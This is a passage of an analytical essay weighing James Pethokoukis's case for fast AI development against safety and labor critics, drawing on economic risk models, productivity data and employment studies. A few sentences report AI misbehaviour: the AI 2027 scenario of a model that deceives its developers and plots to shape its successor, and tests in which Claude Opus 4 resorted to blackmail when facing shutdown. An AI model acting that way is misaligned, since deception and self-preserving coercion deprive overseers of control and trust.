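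But Jones compares using AI with never using it. He notes that he left out safety research, and that it might be best to wait until such research has reduced the risk. Waiting ten years for a safer system would mean losing ten years of medical progress, a far smaller loss than giving up the longer lives altogether.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly ask how fast technology should advance, while Jones asks how far AI development should go before it stops. In Jones's model, the speed of development before that point doesn't affect the total risk. A temporary pause changes the speed of AI development, but the permanent ban on superintelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill would set a stopping point. Pethokoukis's January argument therefore applies more to a pause than to a ban.

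Jones's model has a single planner who weighs everyone's interests, but in reality a few companies make much of the decision. Jones has suggested that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person, according to *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*, an article from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where he is a senior fellow.

Pethokoukis returned to these models in March 2025 after reading *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025). By his account, the paper found that people with realistic attitudes to risk should accept less than a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction from advanced AI. In *The economics of AI apocalypse* (Pethokoukis, 2025), he objected that this result depends on unprovable assumptions about risk and future value, and that small changes in them produce different advice. He is right, but the same objection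 applies equally to the paper he had used two months earlier to argue for speed.

Pethokoukis also made a better objection, that a world without advanced AI isn't safe either, because people already face pandemics, nuclear weapons and other dangers that AI might help with. He agreed that governments should spend "some" more on safety research and thought a federal "moonshot" might be warranted. He also reported a newer estimate by Jones that the ideal spending might be around 16 percent of economic output. Pethokoukis named no figure of his own, but he clearly had something much smaller in mind.

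### What the safety critics say

Few safety critics seem to argue with Pethokoukis by name. Their nearest targets are accelerationists in general and people who expect AI to change the world slowly. For example, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, replies to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists behind the phrase "AI as normal technology." The project is a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI. Its members expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and then to overtake any estimate based on its current limits. That objection would also apply to Pethokoukis's patient forecasts.

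Kokotajlo told Semafor in July 2026, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and added that people who want the abundance have to avoid the risks that come with it.

The critics most fear a failure that nobody can repair. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo's group, describes one in which an advanced model deceives its developers and secretly plans to shape its successor. If the developers press on, they eventually lose control for good. Pethokoukis has written that rich countries can "solve problems as they happen," and they often can, but only if they are still in charge afterward.

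Automated research could also leave people less time to notice that something is wrong. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos in 2026, the model's hacking ability alarmed governments and companies. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* suggests that if AI took over AI research, jumps in capability that large might come every week or even every day, with less human oversight of each one.

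A related argument is that safety research takes time, which is why the step from 2 to 4 percent in the table might be realistic. If extra years let researchers halve the risk of each step, skipping those years doubles it. In a discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on the forum LessWrong, one participant said that most people who talk of buying time want it for technical work, because such work accumulates in a way that institutional reforms don't. The same person had come to doubt that even a hundred years would be enough. If so, a pause of a year or two would be nearly useless.

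In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate the benefits of delay. Gan models a company that divides its computing power among customers, more capable AI and safety research. In the model, each month of use and each advance carries danger, so delay adds risk. But safety knowledge protects every later system, which can more than offset that added risk.

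In Gan's main scenario, the company would take 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. The chance of losing control along the way is 75 percent. If the company does safety research first and then develops the same systems up to a year late, the chance falls to 8 percent, but customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

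That would be an excellent trade-off, but it comes from a scenario, not data. The 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. His 8 percent already assumes that research is less productive than in his main scenario. If it were much less productive than that, the company could not keep the monthly risk low without falling further behind. Even so, the model is useful because it focuses on the right question, which is how much safety research reduces risk. Pethokoukis's ten-step example leaves out safety research, so more time can only make the outcome worse.

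Competition between countries also complicates the idea that rich societies buy safety. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, one commenter observed that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are." The United States and the Soviet Union got much richer during the Cold War and built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. A model of a planner weighing safety against consumption describes such rivals poorly, because each is weighing safety against the risk of defeat.

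### Pethokoukis's replies in 2026

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed its own way out of the race in *AI 2040*, which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, but life still changes enormously. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, describes growth "roughly doubling every year" and only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

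In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) thought that the economic argument "isn't great," even for a reader who accepts the technological one. He suggested that people can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its premises plainly is, just as jurors may disregard all of a witness's testimony after catching the witness in one lie.

Pethokoukis has good reason to distrust the economics. Jones considered growth of 10 percent a year extraordinary and assumed it to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and the growth in *AI 2040* goes far beyond that. But the courtroom rule is about honesty, and a scenario consists of many separate guesses, so an implausible growth forecast doesn't discredit the rest. An AI could escape human control in an economy growing at 3 percent. Pethokoukis might answer that a technology too weak to transform the economy is probably too weak to take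 it over. That would be a serious argument if slow growth meant weak AI, but he usually attributes slow growth to the time businesses need to reorganize around a new tool, which doesn't indicate how capable or controllable the newest model is.

In his replies, Pethokoukis mostly cites China as a reason a slowdown won't happen. In *FP! Week In Review #43* (2026), he listed it on August 2 among five reasons to doubt that governments would do much to delay AI. The others included political polarization and the Trump administration's inability to manage a major governance effort. These are reasonable predictions, but they don't show that a delay would be unwise. Some also involve government failures that a supporter of regulation would want to fix.

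Competition also does not rule out every delay. Gan cites AI Futures Project estimates that America leads its closest rival by four to eight months, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the most advanced American AI stopped improving. On those figures, the United States could pause for months without losing its lead, but a ten-year pause would require an agreement with China.

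In the same August newsletter, Pethokoukis conceded that he might have been wrong about the politics. More than a thousand people in the AI industry had signed a letter asking Washington to help "deliberately pace the frontier." He thought the letter, along with warnings from chief executives, the backlash against data centers and a hack involving OpenAI, might produce a slowdown. He wondered if forecasters were already expecting one, since their predicted dates for human-level AI kept moving later despite rapid progress. He offered this only as a theory worth considering, and forecasters could also have moved the dates for technical reasons. He discussed what fear of AI might do without agreeing that it was justified, and he still favored "continued AI progress."

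### Doubt and urgency

Pethokoukis doubts that superintelligence is near, but he wants America to prepare for it and to develop AI quickly. In *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, Pethokoukis (2025) said that the decisive moment in *AI 2027* might be two years away, or ten, or might not come until the 22nd century. He opposed any "preemptive pause" and called for faster permits for data centers and reactors. He also wanted American leaders to start talking to China immediately about what each side would do if human-level AI arrived.

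These positions can be consistent. Even a small chance of superintelligence is enough to justify both research on controlling it and talks with China, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. America also has ordinary commercial and military reasons to stay ahead in AI.

Uncertainty about superintelligence makes a pause look premature to him, but it doesn't make the race with China look any less urgent, which is inconsistent. If superintelligence is likely enough that China must not build it first, it is also likely enough to ask whether America could control it. He was unusually frank about that question in the same essay, saying that he knew of "no proven method" for aligning an agent smarter than people, especially one that might resist control.

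Ten weeks earlier, he had approvingly quoted Andreessen's claim that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster. In between, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests when it faced a fictional shutdown. Pethokoukis found this "a little bit unnerving." The report persuaded him to take the control problem more seriously, but not to change his policy position. A year later, after Mythos had alarmed Vice President Vance, Pethokoukis (2026) wrote in *AI needs a report card, not a Washington permission slip* that the model had changed the political debate but not "the right answer."

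## Economic data and the labor-left objection

The labor-left objection applies even if people always keep control of AI. AI systems that do exactly what their owners want could still leave many workers poorer, and Pethokoukis's economic case depends on that not happening in the long run.

Pethokoukis calls the core of this case the Arrow of Prosperity. As he described it in his 2023 essay on the manifesto's critics, new technology raises productivity, higher productivity makes the economy grow, and growth brings "higher incomes for everyone" in the long run.

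Economists broadly agree that technology drives productivity over long periods. If a country only gave its workers more of the same machines, each extra machine would help less than the last, and growth would eventually stall. They disagree about how much AI will add. An article from the Richmond Fed contrasts Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT who expects small gains, with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who expects massive ones. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 percent in total over ten years. He based this on the tasks AI could do at the time, and it can do many more now. In July 2026 Sebastian Mallaby told Pethokoukis that Acemoglu might be too pessimistic, partly because Acemoglu didn't seem to use AI tools himself. But Mallaby also thought companies would need a long time to reorganize around AI.

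Economic growth roughly equals the sum of the growth rates of hours worked and output per hour. America's labor force is growing slowly, so Pethokoukis expects most growth to come from productivity. But if AI raised output per hour by 3 percent a year and hours fell by 2 percent a year because employers needed fewer people, the economy would grow by only about 1 percent a year.

The serious dispute is over whether growth raises everyone's income. In *Productivity and Pay* (2018), Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found that in the United States since 1973, an extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with 0.7 to 1 point more growth in typical pay. This supports Pethokoukis, because it means productivity growth still helps ordinary workers. But typical pay grew much more slowly than productivity over those decades, so something else was holding pay down. Labor-left critics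 mostly blame weaker unions and stronger employers.

### Productivity so far

AI has added little to measured productivity. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper mostly completed in June, reviews the evidence. The authors found that US productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but mostly because of factors that predate generative AI. Most firms still used AI lightly or not at all. The timing is good evidence that AI wasn't the main cause, because the pickup began before businesses had the tools. The review can't rule out a small recent contribution, and the authors think large and lasting effects are likely to come.

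Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that output per hour had risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, but that a few industries produced most of the gain. Productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but this explained little of the overall change. The causation could also be reversed, since fast-improving firms may be quicker to buy new software.

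Productivity growth looks worse by a stricter measure, total factor productivity, which counts only the output that additional labor and capital can't explain. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan (2026) noted in *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* that it grew by 1.11 percent a year after ChatGPT's release, compared with a historical average of 1.23 percent. Over the four quarters to the end of 2025, it grew by 0.32 percent. The two measures don't contradict each other, because output per hour can rise faster than total factor productivity when workers get more equipment.

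Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying About the State of the AI*, called the Fed paper's conclusion unsurprising. He expects the gains to come, and he wrote that when they do, businesses "will be eager to tell us their AI bets are paying off."

The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies already mention AI more and more when they discuss productivity with investors, although AI's effects aren't clear in national data. Executives may also overestimate the benefits. In *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives at US firms and found that measured gains were smaller than the gains executives perceived. Company announcements would therefore be weak evidence that the boom had arrived.

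Pethokoukis has a respectable reason for patience. In *The Age of AI*, Pethokoukis (2025) compared AI with earlier technologies such as electricity, which took a long time to raise productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them. Two months later, in *Productivity paradox*, Pethokoukis (2025) argued that the negligible effect of chatbots so far should be encouraging. That goes too far, because although the history explains why a revolutionary technology might have little effect at first, a disappointing one would also have little effect.

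Most people in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey, which Pethokoukis cited in October, also expected a familiar world at the end of 2030, but a fifth of the AI experts, a sizable minority, did not. The survey records expectations, so it can't show what AI has done to output or jobs. The respondents also answered months before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. That result may have changed some minds about the technology, though perhaps not about how fast companies adopt it.

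### The data-center boom

AI can also raise GDP simply because companies spend money on it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate this effect. He found that building data centers had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Adding the accompanying stock-market boom brought the total to 0.6 percent and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points.

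The effect of construction is small because America imports most of what goes into the buildings. If a company spends $100 million on a data center and $70 million of that buys foreign chips and machinery, only the other $30 million adds directly to GDP.

Unlike the productivity figures, Furman's simulation isolates a cause, but it is only as reliable as the model's assumptions. It also covers only spending on AI. Furman left out any productivity benefits from using it, which he thinks are beginning to appear but are "debatable and not large." His estimate is therefore not evidence for the Arrow of Prosperity, since an equally expensive building boom in something useless would have raised GDP in much the same way while it lasted.

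About half of the effect so far came through share prices, which favored rich households because they own most shares. Furman also expects the extra demand to push up interest rates, which hurts housebuilding. The New Republic adds that data centers are raising the price of land that might otherwise have gone to housing. These side effects are awkward for the abundance movement, which wants more homes above almost everything else.

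### Jobs for beginners

The best evidence that AI has already reduced employment concerns young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records through September 2025 from ADP, the largest US payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other occupations, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The paper controls for shocks to each firm, so a company-wide hiring freeze would not produce this result. The declines were steepest where AI automates work instead of assisting with it, and they remained when technology firms were excluded. AI would produce about this pattern, but so could some other change affecting junior staff in those occupations.

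In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's household survey to examine unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. They found that it hadn't jumped compared with earlier summers, or risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were no longer counted in the official figures added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

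Both studies can be right. A graduate who hoped to become a programmer but ended up waiting tables is employed, and does not appear on payrolls as a programmer.

In *AI and Jobs*, Pethokoukis (2026) forecast disruption within a "dynamic, churning labor market that's familiar to workers." The national figures fit this so far, with unemployment at about 4 percent in September. But churn usually means that people lose one job and find another. If companies stop hiring beginners, the people affected won't have lost a job, but they may have trouble getting the experience they need to qualify for one.

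Furman worries about this in his own profession. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), he estimated that about ten people with AI could now do most of the work of the White House staff of about 35 that he once ran. Young economists learned their trade by doing that work. An office that stops hiring them saves money immediately but may have nobody ready for the senior jobs some years later.

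### Who gets the gains

Pethokoukis (2026), in *The 1960s Automation Freak-Out*, suggested that people worried about automation might learn from the 1960s. Americans feared it then too, also at a time of low unemployment, and mass joblessness never came. This is a fair warning against predicting the end of work, but it is less reassuring about pay, because about three in ten American workers belonged to unions then, compared with one in ten now.

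Acemoglu and his MIT colleague Simon Johnson think such differences decide who gains. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they attack what they call the "productivity bandwagon," the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages. They argue that wages rise when a new technology makes additional workers more useful and workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share. A self-checkout machine does little to meet either condition. It saves the store a cashier's wage without making the remaining cashiers more valuable, and the savings go to the store's owner.

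Labor-left critics' main historical example is the Industrial Revolution, when wages lagged behind output for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen has estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and wages by 123 percent. Large wage gains did come in the long run, as Pethokoukis argues, but a weaver who was twenty in 1780 would have been eighty when they began.

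The reasons for the change matter for AI. Acemoglu and Johnson give much of the credit to unions, political reform and technologies that created new work. Allen emphasizes investment instead. In his account, industry needed a lot of capital, profits paid for it, and wages caught up once there was enough. If Allen is right, wages might catch up again with time, but if Acemoglu and Johnson are right, AI could keep enriching its owners until workers organized or governments stepped in.

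In the 2023 essay, Pethokoukis quoted Carl Benedikt Frey's *The Technology Trap* on how resistance to labor-saving machines had held back growth for millennia. But Frey also describes in that book how early factories hurt many workers, which gave them good reason to resist.

In *Another Sequel to the “Blade Runny” Fallacy About Inequality and Technological Progress*, Pethokoukis (2026) considers it a mistake to connect progress with a more unequal society. He quotes the futurist Herman Kahn, who wanted "reasonably accurate positive images of the future" to replace depressing ones. More hopeful images might well help people support new technology, but Kahn also wanted them to be accurate, which requires some account of how the gains reach workers.

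Pethokoukis has his own reason to care about this. When he criticized *AI 2040*, he said that such rapid growth would certainly provoke an intense public backlash, and he mentioned that Rhode Island had just regulated self-checkouts to protect jobs. He did not draw this conclusion there, but if workers who lose out can use politics to slow a technology down, sharing the gains early is partly a way to keep the technology coming.

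Pethokoukis came close to the labor-left position on speed in his interview with Mallaby. Mallaby would have preferred ten years before AI could build its own successors, instead of three or four. Pethokoukis recalled asking the economist David Autor, who studied how Chinese imports destroyed American factory jobs, whether the United States should have refused to open up to China. Autor replied that perhaps a slower opening would have given people more time to adjust. Pethokoukis doubted that AI could slow down in the same way, but that doubt concerns feasibility and does not answer the argument for more time.

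### The critics and their targets

The manifesto's critics in the press mostly argued with Andreessen. TechCrunch asked in a headline when he had last talked to a poor person, and Gizmodo's Lucas Ropek called the manifesto an apology for "unrestrained capitalism." Pethokoukis called their attack "cartoonish" and guessed that they would hate his book for the same reasons. Ropek had cited Andreessen's claim that productivity growth drives economic growth, wages and new jobs as an example of bad libertarian economics. Pethokoukis considered the claim textbook economics and quoted the liberal Paul Krugman and the conservative Gregory Mankiw in support.

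He was right about most of that sentence, and Ropek had picked a bad example. But Krugman and Mankiw were writing about a nation's overall living standards, which can rise while some people fall behind. A reader commenting below the essay similarly agreed completely that technology drives productivity, but added that not every human problem is about growth.

Later critics on the left have focused on Klein and Thompson. *Abundance* opens in a future where AI has shortened the working week without cutting pay, and people share the profits because AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity." The Revolving Door Project's *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025) asks how anyone would persuade the companies to hand over the money. That is a good question, but Klein and Thompson at least recognize that somebody has to share the profits, a step missing from the Arrow of Prosperity.

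Jacobin's *The “Magabundance” Agenda Is Creating Strange Bedfellows* argues that Democratic presidents after the Second World War also promised to solve conflicts over distribution through growth, and relied on cheap credit to produce it. As finance expanded, it gained more power over how governments could spend. The article is about credit, not AI, but a government that depends on a few AI companies for growth might face a similar problem.

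The New Republic makes the most direct case that abundance politics serves AI firms. It points out that the movement's 2025 conference was sponsored by Chamber of Progress, a trade association whose funders include OpenAI, Amazon and Andreessen's firm, and that one of the movement's main organizations lists AI among its five core policy areas. These ties are worth knowing about, but they prove little about whether the agenda is right, just as Andreessen proved little by saying that fear of AI helps large companies.

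A better argument in the same article is that residents fight data centers with public hearings, air-quality standards and lawsuits, the same tools that abundance writers blame for blocking homes and power lines. In Memphis, Elon Musk's xAI began running a data center without going through the permitting process, and more than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements. Anyone who wants fewer obstacles to building has to say which projects should face fewer, or accept that xAI's neighbors will also have less protection.

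None of these critics addresses Pethokoukis directly. The New Republic names AEI as part of the abundance network but doesn't mention him, and *Power and Progress* came out several months before *The Conservative Futurist*. Their objections still apply to him wherever he makes the same claims, especially about incomes. The charge of serving AI companies concerns the movement's donors and sponsors, so applying it to him requires separate evidence.

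### Where labor and safety critics meet

Sanders brought the two groups of critics together. In October 2025 he published a Senate staff report warning that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, although the staff had used ChatGPT to judge which jobs were at risk. Two months later he called for a national moratorium on new data centers. By September 2026, he and Casar were proposing to ban superintelligence permanently, a demand from the safety critics, who fear human extinction.

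The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would do less for workers than its name suggests. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI after three years of chatbots, none of them close to superintelligence. A company could obey the ban and still replace its junior staff. The bill would mainly protect workers from a later stage, when machines could do nearly every job and employees would have almost no bargaining power.

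Data centers give the two groups a more immediate target. People living nearby worry about how much power and water they use, while safety critics worry about the more capable models they are used to train. Collyns (2026) noted in *Data Centers* that the surge in investment was both lifting the economy and provoking heated opposition. That opposition has already affected elections. In 2025, according to The New Republic, a Virginia Democrat who campaigned against data centers unseated a Republican in a district that includes Loudoun County, the industry's world capital. In Georgia, anger over electricity prices helped Democrats win two statewide seats on the commission that regulates utilities. These results are weak evidence of support for the safety critics, because voters who are angry about their electricity bills may not be worried about superintelligence.

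Pethokoukis takes the opposition seriously as an economic force. After New York imposed its moratorium in July, he quoted JPMorgan's warning that the backlash was "becoming financially material." He expected companies to keep building, but more slowly and at higher cost, which would please Chinese AI firms. A local ban is also weak as a safety measure, because a company that can't build in New York can train its next model in Texas.

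The alliance may also struggle to agree on what should replace the current race. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects a series of questions that Acemoglu posted that autumn. Acemoglu thinks current models obviously do things that conflict with human aims, but he asks "Which humans? Whose objectives?" and sees the danger as "distorted intelligence" more than superintelligence. Some safety critics might accept a few closely supervised companies developing the most advanced AI. For Acemoglu, that could leave the people whose aims he distrusts most in control of the technology.
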